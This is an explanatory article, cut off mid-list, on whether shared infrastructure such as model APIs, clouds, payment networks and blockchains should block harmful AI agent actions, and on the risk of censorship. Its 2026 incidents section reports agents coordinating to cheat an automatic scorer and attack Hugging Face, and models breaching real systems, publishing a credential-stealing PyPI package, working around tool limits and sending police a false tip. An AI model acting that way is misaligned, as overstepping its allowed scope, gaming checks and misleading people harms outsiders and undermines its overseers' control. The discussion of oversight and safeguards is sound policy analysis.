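# Blocking harmful AI agent actions at shared infrastructure, and the risk of censorship

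## How an AI agent's actions pass through shared infrastructure

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for a person or organisation with little step-by-step supervision. It may buy goods, send messages, rent computers or run code. It depends for nearly all of this on services that other companies operate, including model hosting, data centres, the networks that deliver web pages, banks, card schemes and, increasingly, blockchains. Such a service is a chokepoint when so many actions must pass through it that its operator can observe or stop them. Some researchers and officials want chokepoint operators to block harmful agent actions in transit, roughly as banks already stop payments to people under sanctions. Critics expect the filters to spread over time to people and actions that have nothing to do with safety, and to become censorship.

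### From a model's text to an act in the world

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the outside world, for instance with a flight-booking site. It can also work from a loose instruction, such as "find a cheaper supplier", whereas a conventional program needs exact instructions.

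A language model produces only text, and the code around it turns that text into actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this code and the tools it connects "scaffolding". The model writes a command, the scaffolding passes it to a tool such as a web browser or a payment program, the tool returns a result, and the model writes its next command based on that result. To affect anything beyond the user's own machine, the agent therefore almost always needs someone else's computer to accept a request, so outsiders can intervene there without changing the model.

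Chan and colleagues compare this with road safety, which relies on controls on the road, such as traffic lights and speed cameras, as well as driver training. Developers already train models to refuse harmful tasks, but that training sometimes fails. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that responsibility for agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can make agents reliable and secure alone.

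### One errand, layer by layer

Suppose a small company tells its agent to rent a server and pay a supplier. Commercial services already support much of this. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large web delivery network and sells hosting, announced in April that an agent could open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and put an application online on its user's behalf. The user must accept the terms of service and can choose to require their approval, but the process needs no other human step. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number.

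An agent's task starts at the model, which the scaffolding usually reaches through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The company that operates the API, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, receives the user's instruction and the results of earlier steps, and sees more of the task's purpose than any other operator on the route. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, versions of the company's own model that check conversations for particular kinds of violation as they happen, and human reviewers who work alongside them. Anthropic's usage policy allows it to block a single output, or to slow, limit or end a customer's access.

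Model companies ban many accounts. Between January and June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System trust reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. These figures cover all users, not just agents, and they don't show how often bans are wrong, because there were far fewer appeals than bans. An agent that runs on a downloadable model on its owner's hardware doesn't pass through this layer.

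The server sits in a cloud, a set of data centres that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that a cloud provider has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on the use of its hardware. From these it can probably work out what type of job a machine is running and how much computation the job has used. It cannot check finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The paper focuses on the few customers who build the most advanced models, whose workloads are conspicuous. A single rented server is harder to judge, because a stock database and a phishing site may look much alike in billing and hardware data. The provider can turn a customer away, restrict the account or switch the machine off. The paper suggests switching the machine off when an AI system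 behaves like a computer worm.

To fetch the invoice, the agent visits the supplier's website. Many sites use a delivery network, a company whose machines around the world keep copies of pages and relay visitors' requests. This company sees the visitor's network address, the page requested, the speed and pattern of requests, and the label the visiting software gives itself, which may be false. It often handles the site's encryption too, in which case it can also read the contents of the request. It does not see the instruction that sent the agent there. It can refuse the request, slow it down or demand proof that a human is present, either because the site's owner asked it to or because of its own policy.

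When the agent pays by card, the payment passes from the supplier's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. Together these firms can see the account holder, the merchant, the amount and the time, but seldom exactly what the money buys. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of agents' payments over blockchains, that card networks authorise each agent payment separately, which they consider a defect for work that involves many tiny payments. Separate authorisation helps anyone who wants to block harmful actions, because each payment can be declined. The card networks are seeking agents' business despite this limitation. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa has nearly 50 AI partners in production and expects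 that number to double in the coming months.

An agent can instead pay with a stablecoin, a token that a company issues on a blockchain and pegs to a currency such as the dollar. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that agents increasingly buy digital services with cryptocurrency. Under x402, one of the schemes that Zhang and colleagues survey, the supplier's server answers the agent's request with the amount due, the type of token and the address to pay. The agent then repeats the request with the payment or proof of payment attached, and no bank approves the transfer.

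The stablecoin's issuer, like anyone else, can see the two addresses and the amount on a public blockchain. It usually knows who is behind an address only if that person has bought tokens from it or redeemed them. Its main power is that, like most issuers, it can probably freeze its tokens at a chosen address, including any that arrived there for innocent reasons.

The stablecoin payment settles on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions with no central operator. Many independent computers keep identical copies of the record and add transactions in batches called blocks. Anyone who pays the fee can submit a transaction, and once the network has settled it, nobody can easily remove it. A sanctions list is a government's published list of individuals, companies and sometimes blockchain addresses that people under its jurisdiction may not deal with. The US list comes from the Treasury's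 Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

Filtering has been measured better on Ethereum than on any other blockchain. Computers called validators take turns proposing the next block, mostly with help from specialist builders and relays. Any validator, builder or relay can leave out a payment because it involves an address on a blocklist. The payment can still enter a later block, so a single refusal only delays it.

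The company that runs the model may be able to see that a server is meant for fraud, but only if the fraudster is its own customer. Ethereum's validators process all payments on that network but see little beyond addresses, amounts and program code. No one sees the whole task, because the cloud provider sees only a server rental, the content delivery network a page request, and the issuer a transfer. Each of these may look harmless even when the task is harmful.

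### Four ways to intervene

An operator can refuse a single action, as when a classifier blocks one output or a bank declines one payment. This leaves the agent's other work alone, but the operator must judge each action separately, using only the part of the context it can see.

Shared infrastructure can also cap or delay an agent's actions. In the Cloudflare arrangement, Stripe by default limits an agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider. The cap limits losses from honest mistakes as well as fraud, and nobody has to decide whether a purchase is harmful. It inconveniences users with larger needs, but they can raise it. A delay can also limit losses by giving a person time to check an action before the money or data has gone.

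Suspending the account goes further, because it stops everything the customer does through the service. It works best where the operator can tie the account to a real person. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to do this by verifying a client's identity before serving them. On a public blockchain, a new address costs almost nothing, so whoever runs a blocked agent can start again from another one.

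An operator can also exclude AI agents as a class, whatever the individual agent is doing. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, and Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase have announced limits of their own, as Albu reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). A class ban requires little judgement, because the operator has to recognise an agent but not assess its conduct. However, it also causes the most overblocking, which is the stopping of harmless actions along with harmful ones.

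### Observation and exclusion

Few firms occupy these positions because global networks tend to concentrate around hubs, as the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence*. Newcomers connect to the members with the most connections, a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and the firms at the centre learn more than those at the edge. Once a hub exists, a rival with a better product still has to persuade many users to switch at the same time.

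SWIFT, the service banks use to send one another payment instructions, shows how shared infrastructure can become a means of control unintentionally. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s because they wanted something faster and safer than telex, and partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The internet also has hubs, although its designers meant it to route around blockages. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic runs through roughly 300 cables.

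Such concentration gives a government two powers. One is to gather information as it passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". The other is to limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". A government can have the first power without the second. By their account, in 2019 the United States and its allies had both powers over financial messaging, while on the internet the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting off other states.

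A hub's technical position therefore gives a government power only if the government also has jurisdiction over the hub and a legal apparatus that can give it orders. Farrell and Newman add that this apparatus can be hard to change, because people at home may fear that their government will use a new power against them as well as against foreign adversaries.

They write about how states coerce one another. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton applies both effects to AI agents. Payments are easy to count and flow through few firms, so those firms can watch agents and cut them off. Denton accepts that agents could hold cryptocurrency, but argues that they must still exchange it for ordinary money somewhere, and expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become chokepoints too.

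### What the dispute is about

Filtering means refusing or delaying requests that a service could technically carry, because of who sends them or what they do. Censorship has two meanings. In the technical literature on blockchains, it means leaving out or delaying valid, fee-paying transactions because of their source or content, whether or not doing so is justified. A validator who skips a payment from a thief's address censors it in this sense. In political use, censorship means illegitimate suppression, so people who agree on every fact about a filter can still disagree about whether it is censorship.

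People who object to filtering usually want infrastructure to have credible neutrality, meaning that its rules visibly do not favour or disfavour particular people or uses. They fear drift, in which a filter grows beyond its original purpose. It may cover new targets or grounds, pass to different decision-makers, or spread to other layers. For example, a host might begin by removing servers that spread malware and later also remove lawful sites that embarrass a minister. Drift can be legitimate, since a legislature may extend a filter openly and for good reasons. Capture is always an abuse, in which someone uses a filter to benefit its operator, a competitor, a pressure group or a government instead of serving the stated safety aim. A payment company would be doing this if it cited safety to shut out agents that steer customers to a cheaper rival.

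People disagree about whether operators of shared services should block harmful agent actions, and whether such blocking tends to grow into political censorship. Some of the disagreement is about values, which measurement can't settle, but much of it is about facts. If blocked agents move to another service, a filter burdens honest users and adds little safety. If operators can't distinguish fraud from a legitimate purchase, they will block both or neither. Earlier filters provide evidence about whether filtering usually expands, and whether it shrinks again once the law behind it changes. If expansion is a real danger, much depends on whether it could be limited by a network that is technically unable to filter, or by courts and narrow legal orders that hold the operator to the original task.

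## The case for blocking at chokepoints

People who favour blocking want to be able to stop an agent after its developer has released it. Many current and proposed AI rules apply earlier, to the advanced chips that developers need to train the most capable models. Denton accepts that computing power is a useful point of control, because officials can detect it, measure it and deny it to a particular buyer, and because few companies supply it. But a model can become much more capable after training if it is given better prompts, longer texts to read, or tools such as a web browser. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls this "unhobbling". These gains need little extra computing power, so rules about chips miss them.

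### Denton's proposal for financial access

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, published the post on the staff blog in September 2025. The post is a personal view and not Bank policy.

It treats money as another tool that makes an agent more capable. An agent with money can hire people for jobs it cannot do, buy computing power to run copies of itself, or pay for advertisements to influence public opinion of AI. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all announced plans to build payments into agents' work, so Denton expected agents to routinely receive limited spending power.

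Denton finds that finance has the same four properties that make computing power controllable. Financial activity is quantifiable and concentrated in a few firms. It is also detectable, because know-your-customer, anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules already require those firms to look for illegal payments, and excludable, because the firms can refuse a payment or a customer. A government that wanted to control agents could extend this system instead of building a new one.

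The post lists five possible rules but doesn't give detailed designs. The first would require registration of any wallet (an account or program that holds money and authorises payments) that an agent controls. A bank would then know that software was spending the money. The second, "enhanced API management", would tighten control over the interfaces through which programs send payment instructions, perhaps by restricting which programs may connect.

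Another rule would limit what an agent's wallet may buy, how many payments it may make or how much it may spend. The fourth would require a payment system to flag unusual activity by an agent and refer it to someone with the authority to decide. The last, which is the only general cut-off, would give authorities powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in a high-risk situation. The other rules mostly make agents visible or limit the damage they can do, and a supporter could accept them without wanting anyone to judge whether each purchase is harmful.

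Together the rules would create a two-tier financial system, in which people keep their present freedom and agents have less. The system depends on registration, but an unregistered agent that pays with its owner's card looks much like its owner, and people who plan to commit fraud have the most reason to avoid registering. Denton leaves open who would run the system. A central bank might hold the emergency powers, consumer regulators might keep the register, and industry bodies might set the API standards, or a new authority might do all three.

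Denton says enforcement need only be centralised enough to "impose adequate frictions on undesired behaviour", and does not expect such rules to catch every agent. An agent that loses its card might still find a person to pay on its behalf, or use cryptocurrency, but each workaround takes time, costs money and creates another chance of discovery. That could make a fraud that relies on thousands of small payments unprofitable, but it offers less protection against harm that needs only one payment.

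The post also makes the bolder claim that cutting agents off from services such as Visa, SWIFT or Stripe could work as a "kill switch", because an AI system without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy.

Denton calls the approach "reversible unhobbling", meaning that people give an agent a tool they can take back. This is attractive when nobody knows how dangerous agents will be, because society benefits from agents that can pay while still being able to stop them. A developer who publishes a model's weights, by contrast, cannot recall the copies. Denton adds that governments may scale the rules back if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated. A bank can restore an agent's access in a moment, but to scale back the rules a government has to choose to give up a power, and Denton gives no evidence that governments do.

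### Controls outside the model

Denton's list draws on a broader proposal by Chan and colleagues, who use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agent, that shape how it interacts with the world. They give several reasons for working on this infrastructure as well as on the model. Developers have not found a reliable way to make models resist deliberate manipulation, so a business may want further assurance before it deals with an agent. Training one agent also does little to determine how the many agents built by different companies will treat one another and the people they meet. And by restricting an agent's interactions, a service limits the harm the agent can do, whatever the cause of the bad behaviour.

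The first of the proposed infrastructure's three functions is attribution, which means connecting an action to whoever is responsible for it. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when someone has a legal claim. Certificates would attest to facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much a human supervises it.

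An agent ID would carry this information from one service to the next. It could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which matters because an agent can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If a cloud provider and a bank saw the same ID, they could discover that the server and the payment belonged to one job, but they would need permission to compare records. The combined record would also be valuable to a thief or a secret police force. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding won't suit every use.

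The second function is to shape interactions. The idea closest to a chokepoint is an agent channel, a separate route into a service for agents' traffic. Suppose a piece of text hijacks any agent that reads it and makes the agent pass it on. A service could close its agent channel until the danger had passed, without affecting its human customers. This would be a temporary class ban with a specific trigger. An oversight layer is narrower. It monitors an agent's actions and lets a person or a trusted automated system reject one before it takes effect, as a bank does when it holds a suspicious transfer. Chan and colleagues also discuss ways for agents to communicate and make binding commitments, which have less to do with blocking.

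The third function is to detect harm and repair it. Incident reports from people and other agents could reveal what an agent is doing on its owner's hardware, where no intermediary can observe it directly. Rollbacks would undo an agent's actions, much as banks already void fraudulent payments. Where a rollback is possible, an operator has less reason to block doubtful actions in advance. But a rollback can't undo a physical injury, and developers and users may take less care if someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes.

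Most of this plan deals with identifying agents and correcting errors, so it only partly supports blocking. Some of it would also need wide adoption. An agent ID, for example, is useless until other services recognise it, though an oversight layer helps even the first company that installs it.

Chan and colleagues give two warnings from the internet's history. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one analysis found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, because networks could not verify the routing information they received from one another. A more secure version of the routing protocol has spread slowly. Chan and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to replace flawed infrastructure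 once everyone depends on it, but it is also an example of overblocking.

### What agents did in 2026

The dangers were mostly hypothetical when Chan and colleagues wrote. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must retrieve a hidden code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had used an unauthorised message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

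Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat in the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to their recorded reasoning, they most often wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nobody had ordered an attack, so a filter that looked for malicious customers would have found none.

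The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

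Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 compromised a real website that had the same name as the fictional target of an exercise. In a separate exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers download Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

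The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble with Mythos 5 after deliberately giving it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards in both this test and Anthropic's four cases, as is normal when measuring what a model can do. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way.

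Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a further, milder group of cases. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

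Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say that it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. The recipient's system held the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

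### Where someone could have stopped them

In the Hugging Face case, the agents could first have been stopped at the boundary of OpenAI's own test environment, but that boundary failed. Hugging Face was the next operator able to refuse their requests. Within hours, hundreds of agents were taking data from the site, and that volume alone might have justified slowing or suspending them, even if nobody understood their purpose. The investigation doesn't show whether such a limit would have worked, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

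The malicious package is the clearest example of harm passing through shared infrastructure. The agent's package reached programmers through PyPI, so the repository was in a position to stop it. Holding new packages for a few hours while scanners examined them might have prevented all 15 infections, though it would also have delayed every honest publisher, including those with urgent security fixes. Scanning is also risky. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware, and Claude's code stole credentials there and reached more of the company's systems.

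Opus 4.7's attack on the website would have been harder for an outsider to recognise. A delivery network or host might have detected an intrusion, but it could not have known that the agent had the wrong target. The organisers of the exercise could have prevented the confusion by choosing a name no real company used and checking that the environment had no internet connection. Likewise, the institute was best placed to act in the British test because it knew the limits of the exercise and could have halted any run that crossed them.

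The police tip would have looked ordinary to almost everyone who handled it. A delivery network would have seen a visitor using a form as intended. Anthropic knew that the visitor was a model inventing tasks for itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. A fixed rule in the browsing tool against sending any form would have stopped the tip without requiring any judgement about harm, but it would also stop an agent from booking a table. The police site's own system caught the tip and labelled it spam, but Fortune doesn't explain why, so the label may have had nothing to do with recognising an AI agent.

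In most of these cases, the developer or tester was best placed to intervene because they knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. Shared services were a second line of defence, valuable because the first sometimes fails. Banks and card networks had no obvious role. The July break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, is hard to reconcile with Denton's claim that AI systems need financial access to act at a meaningful scale. A payment filter would have been more relevant to an example in Denton's post, in which OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user, a Washington Post journalist. But a cap at Stripe's default of $100 a month would still have allowed that purchase, while a request for the user's approval would have stopped it.

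The October cases also complicate the argument about friction. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A fraudster gives up when the obstacles cost more than the fraud earns, but a persistent agent may try another route at little expense. Refusing one action could therefore redirect the agent without reducing the harm. This favours measures that halt the whole task, such as suspending the account and alerting its owner, even though they interrupt more legitimate work.

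### Whether good training would be enough

If bad training causes such behaviour, developers could fix the training without involving banks, hosts and networks. Anthropic's research gives this objection some support. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed practice tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models did nothing comparable in the same simulations. The company also searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of real intrusions and found only the four it already knew about, although in many of those transcripts the model had no internet access to misuse.

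The same work shows why training alone is an unreliable defence. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for repair. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company suspects these flaws contributed to the incidents, and says its models "are not perfectly aligned".

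Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic already runs its released models with classifiers too, even though it has good reason to trust its own training.

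Better training also cannot help when the user intends harm. A well-behaved model may carry out one harmless-looking part of a fraud because it hasn't been shown the rest. Other users download a model, modify it and run it themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that checks on the big AI companies could achieve little if many people did this.

These answers show that some control is needed outside the model, but a developer's own classifier is such a control, and it has more context than a bank or a web network. The argument for involving other companies is strongest where no developer is monitoring the agent, as when someone runs a modified model at home. That agent may still need someone else's server, website or payment service, and the companies that run them may be the only ones able to refuse it.

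## The case for neutral infrastructure

People who want shared services to stay neutral think a service should carry what its customers send and leave judgements about harm to users, developers, courts and whoever receives the request. They don't defend fraud or break-ins. They draw on four arguments that predate today's AI agents, from engineering, blockchain design, transport law and free speech. Not all of these arguments protect software as well as people.

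### Knowledge at the ends of a network

The engineering argument starts with a program copying a file from one computer to another. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) lists what can go wrong: a disk fault, a software mistake, a memory error, a lost packet or a crash. A network that checks every packet prevents only the damage done in transit, so the receiving program still has to check the whole file. It does this by computing a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and comparing it with the original file's checksum. After that, extra checks inside the network can save time but can't make a correct copy any more certain.

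A partial check can also create false confidence. A network at MIT checked data on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its local networks, and programmers assumed their files were safe. But the check didn't cover copying inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes there about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. A shop that trusts its bank to catch every bad payment could make the same mistake.

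The argument assumes that only the programs at the two ends know enough to do the job completely and correctly. This assumption doesn't require a human to be present, so the argument applies unchanged to AI agents. It also fits most of the 2026 incidents, in which the developer or tester knew more than the services in between.

However, Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule". They accept incomplete measures inside a network when these improve performance. They also describe one that guards against misconduct, in which the network encrypts all traffic automatically so that a misbehaving user or program cannot deliberately leak information. By the same reasoning, a repository that catches only half of all malicious packages may still be useful.

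The designer must also decide which machines are the ends. An online shop is one end of a purchase, so the argument is a reason for a delivery network not to judge the purchase, but not a reason for the shop to accept it. In the file example, both ends want the transfer to succeed, which isn't true of a fraudster's agent and its victim. Clark's follow-up in 2000 dealt with an internet that now included spammers and other malicious users, as Rickard notes in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*. A shop that expects hostile visitors may reasonably hire a delivery network to turn them away. The end-to-end argument counts much more against filters that the network imposes on its own initiative than against filters that one end has requested.

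### Rules that everyone can see are fair

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, is concerned with trust more than knowledge. Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality*, discusses mechanisms, meaning sets of rules and incentives that turn many people's choices into a decision, such as auctions, elections and blockchains. Buterin sets four conditions for a mechanism to be credibly neutral:

- The rules do not name particular people or outcomes.
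- The rules are public, and anyone can verify that the mechanism follows them.
- The rules are simple, because a rule with fifty interacting parameters leaves plenty of room to hide a favour.
- The rules seldom change, because each change lets the authors help their current friends and hurt their current enemies.

A system can be neutral in this sense and still block content. Buterin counts "hide any post that five people flag" as neutral and "hide any post our moderators find prejudiced" as not neutral, although both rules remove posts. The premise is that a large and varied population will keep using a common system only if everyone can see that it is fair and that everyone else sees this too, and people agree on a procedure more easily than on a blacklist.

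This premise concerns fairness to people. Buterin even accepts that, as a temporary measure, a central authority might identify which accounts belong to unique humans and filter out the rest. Applied to AI agents, the four conditions can favor a blunt rule over a more precise one. A ban on all agent logins is simple and public, and it names nobody. A bank's secret fraud model, retrained every week, fails most of the conditions, but it would probably stop far fewer harmless payments than the ban.

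Buterin argues that a good mechanism must be neutral and also solve the problem, since a credibly neutral rule can still be terrible. Where no neutral solution exists yet, he would adopt an imperfect one with safeguards, such as powers that fade unless people explicitly renew them, or a design that users can abandon together if it goes wrong. A filter on agents could likewise expire unless renewed, which would address the worry that governments rarely give up powers voluntarily.

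Ethereum's users often mean something stricter by "credible neutrality". MEV Watch, a site that tracks filtering on the network, defines it as the guarantee that Ethereum will include "any valid, fee-paying transaction". FOCIL, a proposed change to Ethereum, is meant to make that guarantee enforceable. The guarantee applies regardless of who or what sent the transaction, so it protects an AI agent or a thief as fully as any other user.

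### A duty to carry

English and American law has long required common carriers, such as ferries, railways and later telephone companies, to serve anyone who pays the usual price, though a railway could refuse dangerous freight. Net neutrality, a term the law professor Tim Wu popularised in 2003, applies a similar duty to internet providers, which should not block or slow lawful traffic because of its source or content.

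The carrier's duty exists because the public depends on a service that presents itself as open to all. The carrier owes this duty to customers, so software benefits only as something a customer uses. In the 1968 Carterfone case, a useful precedent from American telephone law, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that customers could attach other companies' devices to the telephone network as long as the devices did not harm it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, similarly argue that a website should not make access depend on which browser a person uses, and that an AI agent is another tool of the same kind.

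The legal basis for this argument is weak. Clouds, card networks and online shops are not generally common carriers, and in January 2025 a US appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission had no authority to impose net neutrality even on internet providers. Competition law provides little support either. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to aid its competitors. Verizon did have to share its network, but only because a telecommunications statute required it, and no such statute covers AI agents.

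Pattison and colleagues concede this and ask for new law. They argue on moral grounds that large platforms present themselves as open and neutral when they want to avoid liability for what users do, so they should not also dictate how users reach the content. They add that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also stand between a site and its reader. The neutrality argument is more persuasive against a huge marketplace than against a bank, which has never claimed to be neutral about its customers and has a legal duty to investigate them.

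### Free speech and blunt tools

In a statement called Protect the Stack, the American digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and dozens of other organisations ask infrastructure companies not to police online content, except in rare cases. Their main objection is that these companies' tools are too blunt. Twitter could block one tweet, but Amazon's cloud service can only cut off a whole site or account.

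The people affected may also have no way to appeal, because they often have no relationship with the company that made the decision or don't know it exists. When a court in Argentina ordered a payment processor to stop payments to Uber, the service was cut off overnight. Someone whose agent fails to complete a purchase may be unable to tell whether the shop, the delivery network or the card company refused it.

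The coalition also expects others to take over any system for blocking content. It predicts that once a company has the tools, governments and private groups will demand that it use them more widely, and that a company operating in many countries may end up applying the strictest country's rules everywhere. The coalition gives examples, such as the abuse of platforms' flagging tools and copyright takedowns to silence critics, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

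The premise is that people need these services to speak and be heard, so losing access silences them. In a later post, EFF (2022) judged which services are indispensable by how easily a customer could replace them. It classed undersea cables and basic internet protocols as essential, and payment processors and app stores as "pretty much" infrastructure, since most organisations have no realistic alternative. Content delivery networks mostly didn't qualify. EFF had previously treated Cloudflare's refusal to serve the harassment site Kiwi Farms as an infrastructure decision, but changed its mind after the site returned using free software in place of Cloudflare.

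This test creates a problem for both camps. Blocking works best at services that a blocked agent cannot replace, such as the payment firms at the centre of Denton's plan, but those are the services EFF most wants to keep neutral. EFF objects less to blocking by a delivery network, but the agent's owner can more easily switch to another network.

Free speech is a right of people, so it protects agents only indirectly. Protect the Stack is about content, and much of what agents do is not speech. A company that stops an agent from breaking into a server is not policing opinion. But agents also read, gather and publish information for their users. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) describes how ProPublica journalists used software that imitated an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best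 deals from many shoppers. Other researchers used automated browsers to contact Airbnb hosts, and found that hosts were 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Amazon and Airbnb would have had an obvious motive to block these tools.

### A user's right to send an agent

McSherry and colleagues wrote their brief for *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about whether a website can use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, to keep out its own customers' agents. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional Assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued under the Act, and a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site.

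On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that order aside. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the Act, and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. According to McSherry and colleagues, Comet runs on the user's computer and only that computer contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers process the user's request and choose the next step. This design mattered, and a court would face different facts if an agent logged in from its developer's servers.

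The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. The ruling is narrow because the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds and said Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon may not be able to call an agent's visit hacking, but the decision doesn't require it to let the agent in.

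Pattison and colleagues, writing before the appeal decision, argue for such an obligation. Their main principle, delegation, is that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. The surrogate has no independent claim on the hospital, but a hospital that ignored the surrogate would be overriding the patient.

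Pattison and colleagues distinguish lending an account to an agent from lending it to a friend, which a service can prohibit. They argue that friends get something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an agent gets nothing for itself and would never have become a customer. That is true of the software, but less obviously of the company behind it, which may earn fees or learn from what the agent sees. Pattison and colleagues would treat an agent that secretly collects training data for its developer as exceeding its user's authority.

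Agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for in return for access, and platforms would have to disclose what they block and why. The identification requirement is close to the registration Denton wants and the agent IDs Chan and colleagues propose. The two camps therefore agree on many of the mechanisms, but Denton would use identification to restrict agents, while Pattison and colleagues would use it to get them admitted.

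Platforms could still restrict agents in proportion to concrete risks. A restriction would have to advance its stated aim, be the least restrictive way of achieving it, and do more good than harm. Pattison and colleagues accept these grounds:

- server load and infrastructure costs;
- fraud and abuse;
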